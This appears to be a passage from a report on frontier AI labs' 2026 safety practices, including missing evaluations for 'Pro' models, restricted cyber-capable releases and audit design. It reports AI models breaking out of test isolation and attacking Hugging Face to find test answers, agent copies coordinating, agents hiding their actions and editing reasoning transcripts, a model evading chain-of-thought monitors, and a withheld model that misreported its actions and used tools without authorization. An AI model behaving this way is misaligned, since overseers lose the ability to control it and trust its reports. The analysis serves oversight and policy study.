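Nine days later, on 5 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a slower, far more expensive version called GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only the Thinking version, which the company treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, complained that the strongest version on sale had no published safety tests of its own. ("SOTA" means state of the art.) They compared the scores that OpenAI had announced for Pro with those of its two main rivals:

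| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.3% | 94.4% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 44.4% | 42.7% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 51.4% | 58.7% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 77.1% | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 85.9% | 89.3% | 84.0% |

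GPT-5.4 Pro came first on four of the five benchmarks, though its lead in science is negligible and the labs gave their models different tools on some tests. Mahajan and the co-author inferred that it was probably also the best model at virology questions and other work relevant to catastrophic risks. The inference is plausible, but none of these benchmarks measures those risks directly. The table also leaves out GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it doesn't show how much more capable Pro was than the version OpenAI had tested.

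They had noticed the problem by accident. During another project, they spent $6,000 running a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the Thinking version they had meant to use. Pro scored 78.3% at interpreting scientific figures without tools, about the same as Opus 4.6 with tools. They looked for OpenAI's safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro and found none. OpenAI had released it on 11 December 2025, and they guessed that it had been the best model for biology work with both peaceful and harmful uses until Opus 4.6 appeared 56 days later.

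After readers responded, Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post. "Pro" is probably the same model as Thinking, given more computation through scaffolding, the software around a model that directs its work. One likely method is to have the model attempt a problem several times and select the best answer. Cards had also been missing since at least o3-pro in 2025, and other people had already complained about this. They kept their main criticism because OpenAI sells Pro separately at a much higher price and advertises its better results. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing filters for dangerous requests also apply to it.

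According to a commenter on the post, OpenAI had reasoned for o3-pro that if the underlying model is safe to release, a version that only adds scaffolding must be safe too, because the original checks should have allowed for whatever scaffolding an attacker might build. The commenter said OpenAI hadn't explicitly repeated this argument for later Pro models, though its documentation implied it. A customer can roughly imitate Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having it choose the best reply.

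How much this adds depends on the task. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. A system that always recognizes the right answer will therefore succeed 94% of the time, while one that picks at random will still succeed only 30% of the time. In hacking, an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so repeated attempts with the ordinary model may be nearly as good as Pro. OpenAI's capture-the-flag score already counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. In biology, people often can't recognize the right answer without an experiment, so a system that is good at choosing between answers could offer help that repeated attempts alone wouldn't.

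OpenAI's reasoning therefore holds only if it tests the ordinary model with scaffolding about as good as OpenAI's own. Its Preparedness Framework calls for testing with the best supporting software, and OpenAI reported trying various kinds with GPT-5.4 Thinking. But it warned in the card that "different forms of scaffolding" could draw out more ability than its tests had found. OpenAI couldn't have foreseen every tool that outsiders might build, but it already had Pro, which it was selling on the same day.

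OpenAI ran its biology tests on the Pro version of GPT-5 as well, because extra computation could raise the scores and the Thinking version was near the High threshold. This was sensible, since added ability matters most when a model is just below a threshold. By the same reasoning, OpenAI had less need to test GPT-5.4 Pro in biology and hacking, where it already treated the Thinking version as High. The omission was more serious for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI had rated the ordinary GPT-5.2 below High in cybersecurity but expected a model to reach that level soon, so Pro's extra computation might have taken it over the threshold. OpenAI published no hacking results for GPT-5.2 Pro, though it may have checked this privately.

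A lab should test the system it sells, because that is what customers and any attackers will use, but it needn't repeat every test. For a Pro version, it could rerun the tests where the ordinary model came close to a threshold and publish the results in a short addendum. SB 53 probably doesn't require even that, since the law counts the computation used to train a model, not what a customer pays for afterwards. Competition doesn't explain the omission well, since OpenAI had already run GPT-5.4 Pro on several benchmarks for its launch announcement, and the accidental biology run had cost two outsiders $6,000.

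## April to early September 2026: Restricted releases, a breach during testing and the slowdown on Astra

On 7 April 2026, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it offered access only to selected organizations. By September, OpenAI had delayed two releases and slowed some of its training because of concern about hacking.

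### Claude Mythos Preview and the safer version

Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing and listed Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners, which would use the model to help secure important software (Anthropic, 2026). Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, reported that Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in usage credits and said the model had already found thousands of significant flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Nolan (2026) wrote that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

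Anthropic attributed the danger to models' programming skill. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company as saying that models now code well enough to outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic couldn't remove that skill from a coding model, so it restricted who could use the model.

Anthropic seems to have gone further than its own rules required, since its Responsible Scaling Policy had no cybersecurity threshold when the company released Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Restricting the new model also meant giving up sales to the general public while rivals kept selling theirs. Anthropic still gave up less than a lab that shelves a model, because it could build relationships with some of the world's largest software companies in the meantime.

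By 2 June, the roughly 50 first partner organizations had scanned their own code and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was then admitting about 150 more organizations that met its security requirements. The head start is useful only if the software's maintainers fix the flaws before attackers get a comparable model.

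A general version, Claude Fable 5, followed on 9 June, according to the website mythos.one. It passed high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions in some areas. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, describing the company as "deliberately more conservative" with this release. The public waited 63 days after the preview was announced, slightly longer than the eight weeks between Anthropic's main coding releases the previous autumn.

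### The White House and GPT-5.6

Anthropic had judged the safer version ready, but later in June the White House ordered the company to suspend the use of its Fable and Mythos models over national security concerns. It eased the restrictions only around the start of July. Holmberg (2026) explains in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that officials worried about foreign militaries and intelligence services using such models to find software flaws.

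The White House had similar concerns about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and asked the company to postpone it. OpenAI agreed and delayed the launch by some weeks, to 9 July. The government cleared the model after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI's executives. Holmberg doesn't report which tests officials ran or what result would have blocked the release, so it's hard to judge how much the delay improved safety. OpenAI objected to making such reviews the "long-term default", arguing that they keep the best tools from people and businesses that need them.

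The labs probably lost fewer customers to these delays than they would have to voluntary ones. In June 2026, the two leading coding labs were both under restrictions, so neither could gain much from the other's delay. This protected them only partly, because the restrictions on Anthropic eased about a week before GPT-5.6 came out, and other competitors could keep selling their models.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order meant to set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before release.

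### The breach of Hugging Face

GPT-5.6 came in three versions, of which Sol was the strongest. Within days of the launch, Sol and a second OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The break-in happened during internal tests of hacking ability. The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, entered parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, partly to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company had never intended to release and that was about as large as Sol. Many copies of that model, assigned to separate tasks, had found ways to communicate and pool their work.

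OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the copies discussed with one another. Some copies took increasing risks instead of giving up. OpenAI also found that training may have accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

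OpenAI was slow to notice that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an internal alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI identified its models as the attackers on 20 July and said so publicly a day later. One of its teams had seen unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how significant that activity was.

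### Danger before release

Most of the checks that labs have promised are due at launch, including OpenAI's misuse safeguards, system cards, and the reports that California and the EU require. The White House review of GPT-5.6 also concerned a product about to go on sale. The model that did most of the damage had no launch date, so none of these deadlines applied to it.

The accident also happened during a safety test, which OpenAI ran to find out how dangerous its models were and which safeguards they would need. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI reduced some protections, as its Preparedness Framework recommends. A longer test in a poorly secured environment would have given the models more time to cause harm. Postponing a launch wouldn't have helped either, and it can lengthen the time a powerful model exists only inside a lab, where outsiders can't examine it.

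OpenAI's framework does include some rules for internal use. The rule disputed in February requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but even the stricter reading of it might not have covered these tests. OpenAI could have argued that testing a model is different from deploying it. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the tests in which the break-in occurred, although it was monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents and many of its large training runs.

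OpenAI already had most of the protections that were missing when the breach happened. It later estimated that the monitoring it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. In a test built after the incident, running a model with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT made it more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. These are the company's own estimates, made once it knew what to look for, but they suggest that it could have prevented the breach with tools it had or could soon have built.

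Competition may have led OpenAI to skip them, since monitoring takes computing power that a lab could use for training, but OpenAI didn't give that as its reason. On 4 July, the models' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The tests had resumed by 8 July, one day before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. The company may have hurried the repairs, but the four-day gap doesn't show that it did, and the model mainly responsible wasn't part of the launch.

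### Had the models reached Critical?

On 25 July, Nolan reported that several AI safety experts thought the models had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach this threshold in either of two ways:

- Without human help, it finds unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

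Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the criteria led to the same answer, because the model had worked alone over a weekend and exploited several unknown flaws. But he also saw room for dispute, because the flaws in the Hugging Face case might not have covered every severity level, the most serious of which gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

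That doubt affects only the first route. The second route doesn't mention severity, and the July attack fits it fairly well. The models chose their own target, which takes more initiative than carrying out an attack that someone has requested in general terms. The best counterarguments are that Hugging Face may not have been a "hardened" target in the framework's sense, and that many copies together achieved what one might not have managed alone. The second counterargument is weak because OpenAI's framework calls for measuring what a model can do with the best available support.

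In July, OpenAI left open the question of a Critical rating while it carried out a review overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. On 7 August, it said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was rating Critical, which implies that it had never given the research model that rating. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deactivated the research model by then. A duty to halt that model's development would therefore have changed little after July. The rating still mattered as a precedent because OpenAI was about to face the same question with a model it wanted to sell.

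### What OpenAI paused in August

OpenAI's staff saw Astra's latest test results in early August. On the night of 6 August, they concluded they could not rule out the Critical level, and the company announced this the next day. It said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. It also announced that it was tightening security, monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and pausing any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet the new rules.

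On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public case of a leading lab holding back a model specifically because of hacking.

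| Date | Astra's status | On hold | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules | Astra work that did |
| 18 August | Possibly Critical | The largest planned training run and many Astra and hacking-related jobs | Smaller training runs, tests, and Astra work that met the rules |
| 28 August | No new rating announced | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which OpenAI restarted that day |
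| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run and preparations for release |

The new monitoring increased the computing power needed for monitored work by roughly 20%. With the same computing power available, a 30-day job would take 36 days, a delay that a competitor could avoid by skipping the monitoring. OpenAI aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false or pause the work. A model could therefore misbehave for about an hour after detection, which is a long time for an automated attack but much shorter than the July intrusion, which lasted days.

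### "Halt further development"

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at Critical in cybersecurity until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had put off defining that standard, and the 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months after publishing version 2, OpenAI had to design that response while the model was in training.

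The two-week pause is weaker evidence of compliance than it first appears. On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 1 September, it wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its systems, and a spokesperson told Forlini that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". If the pause began soon after OpenAI discovered its role in the incident on 20 July, most of it was over before the company first suspected that Astra was Critical. Only the partial stop from 7 August and the continued hold on the largest run were clearly responses to the threshold.

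OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt hadn't begun on 7 August because it had only failed to rule out Critical. That would be a change from February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that rating out. OpenAI has little reason to be less cautious about Critical, which is the more dangerous level.

A better defence is that the duty may have ended quickly. Under the framework's wording, OpenAI may resume work once it has *specified* a Critical standard, which could take much less time than building every safeguard. The company listed new controls on 7 August, so it could say that it specified the standard immediately and then allowed only work that complied. However, it had reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before, and it didn't identify those controls as the Critical standard in either August announcement. Outsiders therefore can't tell when the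 duty ended, or whether OpenAI was following this rule or improvising a new one.

Some work on Astra had to continue, because a lab can't find out whether a model is Critical, or whether its safeguards work, without running it. OpenAI gave safety research priority when it moved jobs to more secure systems. The need to run the model justifies testing, but it's a poor reason to keep training the model to be more capable. OpenAI said that some Astra training met the new requirements and continued. This partial pause wasn't literally a halt, but it served much of the rule's purpose, because the riskiest work stopped until OpenAI had better protections.

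The longest hold also affected future versions of Astra more than the one OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were training for those future versions. It restarted the main run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place, so the restart may have complied with the framework. But OpenAI did not announce that Astra had reached Critical until four days later.

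### Anthropic's case against a pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its slowdown, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic said its protections prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary.

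The two labs agreed in principle that work could continue where the safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI had concluded that some of its own weren't. Pausing a lab whose protections already work would delay its work without making anyone safer. But Anthropic's argument depends on people applying the safeguards correctly, and a report on how safeguards should work offers limited protection against their mistakes. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. They did so through internet access that Anthropic had accidentally given them, not by escaping from a closed environment.

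The disagreement also reversed the labs' usual roles. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, but OpenAI's framework still included a duty to halt. Both labs were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to avoid both a long delay and a scandal.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to reach a reasonable level of safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the length of the pause would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment. He also said that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the pause, which suggests that competition for staff can reward caution. Several safety leaders had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's shorter tests in 2025.

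Anthropic released its next general model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI might well have released first without the slowdown, but neither company is known to have chosen its date because of the other.

### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave the model final ratings of Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

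For the cybersecurity rating, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and standard research tools but no advice. Astra broke through the protections of a widely used web browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

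The outside evidence was more mixed. The testing company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have kept the model at High by citing these results or by arguing that two successes fell short of the "many" systems in its definition. Instead, it chose the rating that created more work for itself, as it had with GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

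Anyone could use Astra for ordinary tasks, but OpenAI limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It would later widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests of whether the model would write a working demonstration of an attack, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of tasks and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

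Forlini reported that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so restricted access was also a way to sell a premium product. Strict limits can also hurt defenders. During the July attack, Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model because Anthropic's models refused to help.

OpenAI's main safeguards covered development, misuse and misalignment:

- Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and monitored all its work with software tools. New versions had to pass an alignment test before staff could use them, at first only in a restricted rollout.
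- To prevent misuse, it trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and used classifiers to detect and block harmful answers. Accounts that looked risky got a more cautious version.
- A separate system checked customers' sessions for signs that Astra was acting outside its instructions, and it could pause or end them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal Safeguards Report, and leadership decided that the protections were sufficient for a public launch. They applied the same loosely worded standard that OpenAI uses for models at the High level.

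Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests disguised to get past its training, up from 59% for Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had designed the requests to defeat earlier models. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten different disguises would still have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra. This is why OpenAI added the classifiers, which weren't part of that test. Four outside companies that attacked the whole system found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

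The protection against misaligned actions had a more basic weakness because it relied heavily on reading Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. But OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide long, complicated reasoning, and in ordinary tests Astra broke security rules less often than Sol.

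The monitoring for customers also reviewed actions as they happened rather than approving them beforehand, so the model could do harm before the system intervened. The institute reported that, despite the weeks of delay, limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It didn't complete its tests of how well monitors could follow Astra when the model worked as an agent, which is how many customers would use it for coding.

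On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of these limits. It added that finding no failures in its alignment tests didn't establish that Astra would behave reliably in other settings.

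## May to December 2026: New rules, outside auditors and postponed models

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by departing from its own Preparedness Framework. The law requires a large lab to comply with the framework it publishes. On 28 May, OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices line up with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

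### Which promises the law still reaches

According to OpenAI (2026), the new governance document covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as model reports, security, incident response and advice from outside experts. The Preparedness Framework remains the "foundation" of the company's approach and includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The governance document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties.

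OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework the day before it released o3 in April 2025. The subject returned as manipulation in the legal document, presumably because the EU's Code lists it among the risks signatories must assess.

A promise is easiest to enforce if it appears in both OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its governance document. If it appears only in the framework, OpenAI can argue that it wrote the governance document to satisfy the law and that the rest is voluntary. For example, the February dispute centred on a sentence that requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of certain models. If the governance document doesn't repeat that requirement, OpenAI could ignore it and tell California that SB 53 doesn't cover it.

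That argument could fail in court. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to a lab that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI rests on other laws as well, so it doesn't depend on which document counts as the SB 53 framework.

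Anthropic had already separated its legal document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and there is a legitimate reason to do so. If every ambitious promise can lead to a million-dollar penalty, a lab's lawyers will advise it to make fewer of them. With two documents, the lab can promise more than the law requires, but the extra promises depend on its reputation, much as they did before 2026.

### OpenAI's request to California

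SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose its models' July break-in at Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible had no release date and nobody was hurt. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, as Anthropic and Meta did with similar incidents a few days later.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition might not cover a model that moved through its own developer's research systems, or one that altered an outside website without reading anything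 confidential. Yet the early warning that OpenAI missed in May and early July was activity inside its own systems.

The request also suited OpenAI commercially, because it was already paying for new monitoring and the amendment would have made its rivals pay for something similar. The rule was sensible despite this selfish motive, because when each lab is reluctant to pay for something its competitors don't, a law that makes them all pay removes the disadvantage.

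OpenAI's past made some people suspicious. It had fought California's first attempt at such a law in 2024 and didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. The Next Web quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who found the company's claim to have supported the law "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

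OpenAI made the request ten days before the legislative session ended. Neither Newsom's office nor Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, responded to Politico's questions about the request. No such amendment is known to have passed, which would leave the matter to the 2027 session. California has to review the law every year.

### Enforcement, and the framework OpenAI was rewriting

As of early December 2026, neither California nor the EU is known to have penalized a lab over a model release. California came closest with its November lawsuit, but the suit concerns OpenAI's summer tests of experimental models. The EU's AI Office gained the power to impose fines only four months earlier, and regulators often take longer than that to investigate a single company. The lack of fines is therefore poor evidence that the year's launches complied with the rules.

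OpenAI had also said in the summer that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but no new version is known to have appeared by early December. If none had, OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November under the April 2025 version, which left the safeguards for models at the Critical level to be decided later. OpenAI described its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra in announcements and a system card, but these cover only that model, whereas a framework would commit OpenAI to safeguards for the next one.

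### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (later listed under its owner, SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed.

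The accord has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026) summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

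The accord contained no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported, and the companies agreed on deadlines with it in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
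| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members, which companies only "aim" to hold | 31 January 2027 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had safety teams for years, so the main change for them is the auditor. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board review is weaker still, because a company can "aim" to hold a meeting without holding it.

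The accord also leaves the launch decision with the companies. So does the executive order that Trump signed in June, which invites labs to show models to national security agencies 30 days before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But the White House had made Anthropic suspend two models that same month, so labs had reason to take its wishes seriously even though the review was voluntary.

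### What an auditor would need to see

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's CEO, proposes laws that would go further. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators would judge whether the lab's safety practices are adequate and verify that those practices "operate as described". Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

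The second part is the one that bears on broken promises, and it is easier. An auditor doesn't have to know how dangerous a model is to find out whether the lab ran the tests it said it would. What the auditor has to see depends on how the lab may have fallen short:

| Possible gap | Evidence needed | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| The lab skipped a check | Every test the framework calls for, with dated records of each run | Fine-tuned models that OpenAI reportedly didn't test before April 2025 |
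| The lab shortened a check | The original test plan, and testers' requests for more time | GPT-4o's single week |
| The lab published a report late | Public dates | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |
| The lab declared a model outside the rules | Scores for the new model and its predecessor in each area of danger | GPT-4.1 |
| The lab changed or reinterpreted a rule | Drafts of the rule and minutes of the meetings that approved it | GPT-5.3-Codex |

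Outsiders can do only the third of these checks without the lab's help. If a test was shortened, the most revealing document may be an email in which a manager refuses a tester's request for another week. Auditors who receive only finished reports won't see that email.

The auditor would also need records of how staff use models before release. Alan Chan of the research group GovAI said at a briefing in September that models inside the labs often haven't gone through much safety testing, and that published evaluations may not represent how the labs use those models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan suspected missing safeguards had contributed to some of the year's incidents, though he named no specific case. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged testing models without the protections they use for the public.

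Those records may not be trustworthy either. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". So an auditor should get original logs, stored where the model can't edit them, and should read a sample themselves rather than rely on an AI summary.

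The auditor's chance of finding a skipped test depends on how that sample is chosen. Suppose a lab releases eight models in a year and skips a required test for two of them. An auditor who examines three of the eight at random has about a 64% chance of catching at least one of the two. If the lab chooses the three, it can leave out both and reduce that chance to zero.

Under the accord, the companies hire their auditors, so an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford raised a related worry in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He said companies might use third-party evaluation to shape regulation for their own benefit. Anthropic's right to veto METR's review of its February risk report was a similar weakness, though the company didn't use the veto.

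A slow audit also can't prevent a hurried launch. If an auditor starts on 1 January and takes three months, a lab that releases a coding model every six weeks will have released two more before the audit is finished. Requiring the auditor's approval before each launch would solve that problem but move the deadline pressure onto the auditor, who would be holding up a release while a competitor's model was already on sale. An embedded evaluator who watches the testing from the start could at least object before the lab announces a release date.

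### The Astra model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched on 3 September. It had planned to add Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that Astra was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

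Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had got worse in two respects. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also did badly on what OpenAI calls scope authorization, meaning that it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false account of the work can't spot the steps that nobody authorized.

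The model's improvement and its faults may be connected. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI needed to balance this persistence against unauthorized behaviour. Customers who buy a coding agent want it to keep trying when something fails. The copies of OpenAI's research model that attacked Hugging Face had also kept trying at tasks that may have had no solution.

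Nine months earlier, in December 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 even though the reasoning version was more deceptive than its predecessor on impossible coding tasks. The comparison with the September decision is rough, because GPT-5.2 had become more honest in real conversations and OpenAI may have tested the two models differently. Still, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 during a "code red" over Google's progress and withheld the later model after a summer of break-ins. In the week before the September decision, it had disclosed another escape and paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Beaumont reported.

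The timing may have helped OpenAI's image, since its developer conference and the White House meeting were both the next day. But it was also a bad time to withdraw a product, because OpenAI was about to present its new work to programmers.

It isn't clear that any rule required the decision. The Preparedness Framework contains no passing score for honesty or for staying within instructions, and Jain described the standard only as "an extremely high bar". The academics who commented for the Science Media Centre welcomed the decision, but Barez wanted independent oversight of how OpenAI had reached it, and Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. SB 53 requires a public report only for a model that a lab deploys, so outsiders may learn least about the models that a lab considers unfit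 to release.

OpenAI's customers soon had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which arrived in November. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it had the same faults in a less visible form. Barez warned that a model trained to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may still have the problem, and he asked for evidence that any improvement held up outside those tests.

### Anthropic's delay

In July, well before these decisions, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it. The statement is good evidence that people inside the labs feel this pressure, but it does not link the pressure to any particular launch.

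On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down unilaterally, in three ways.

- It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
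- For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It called this an experiment.

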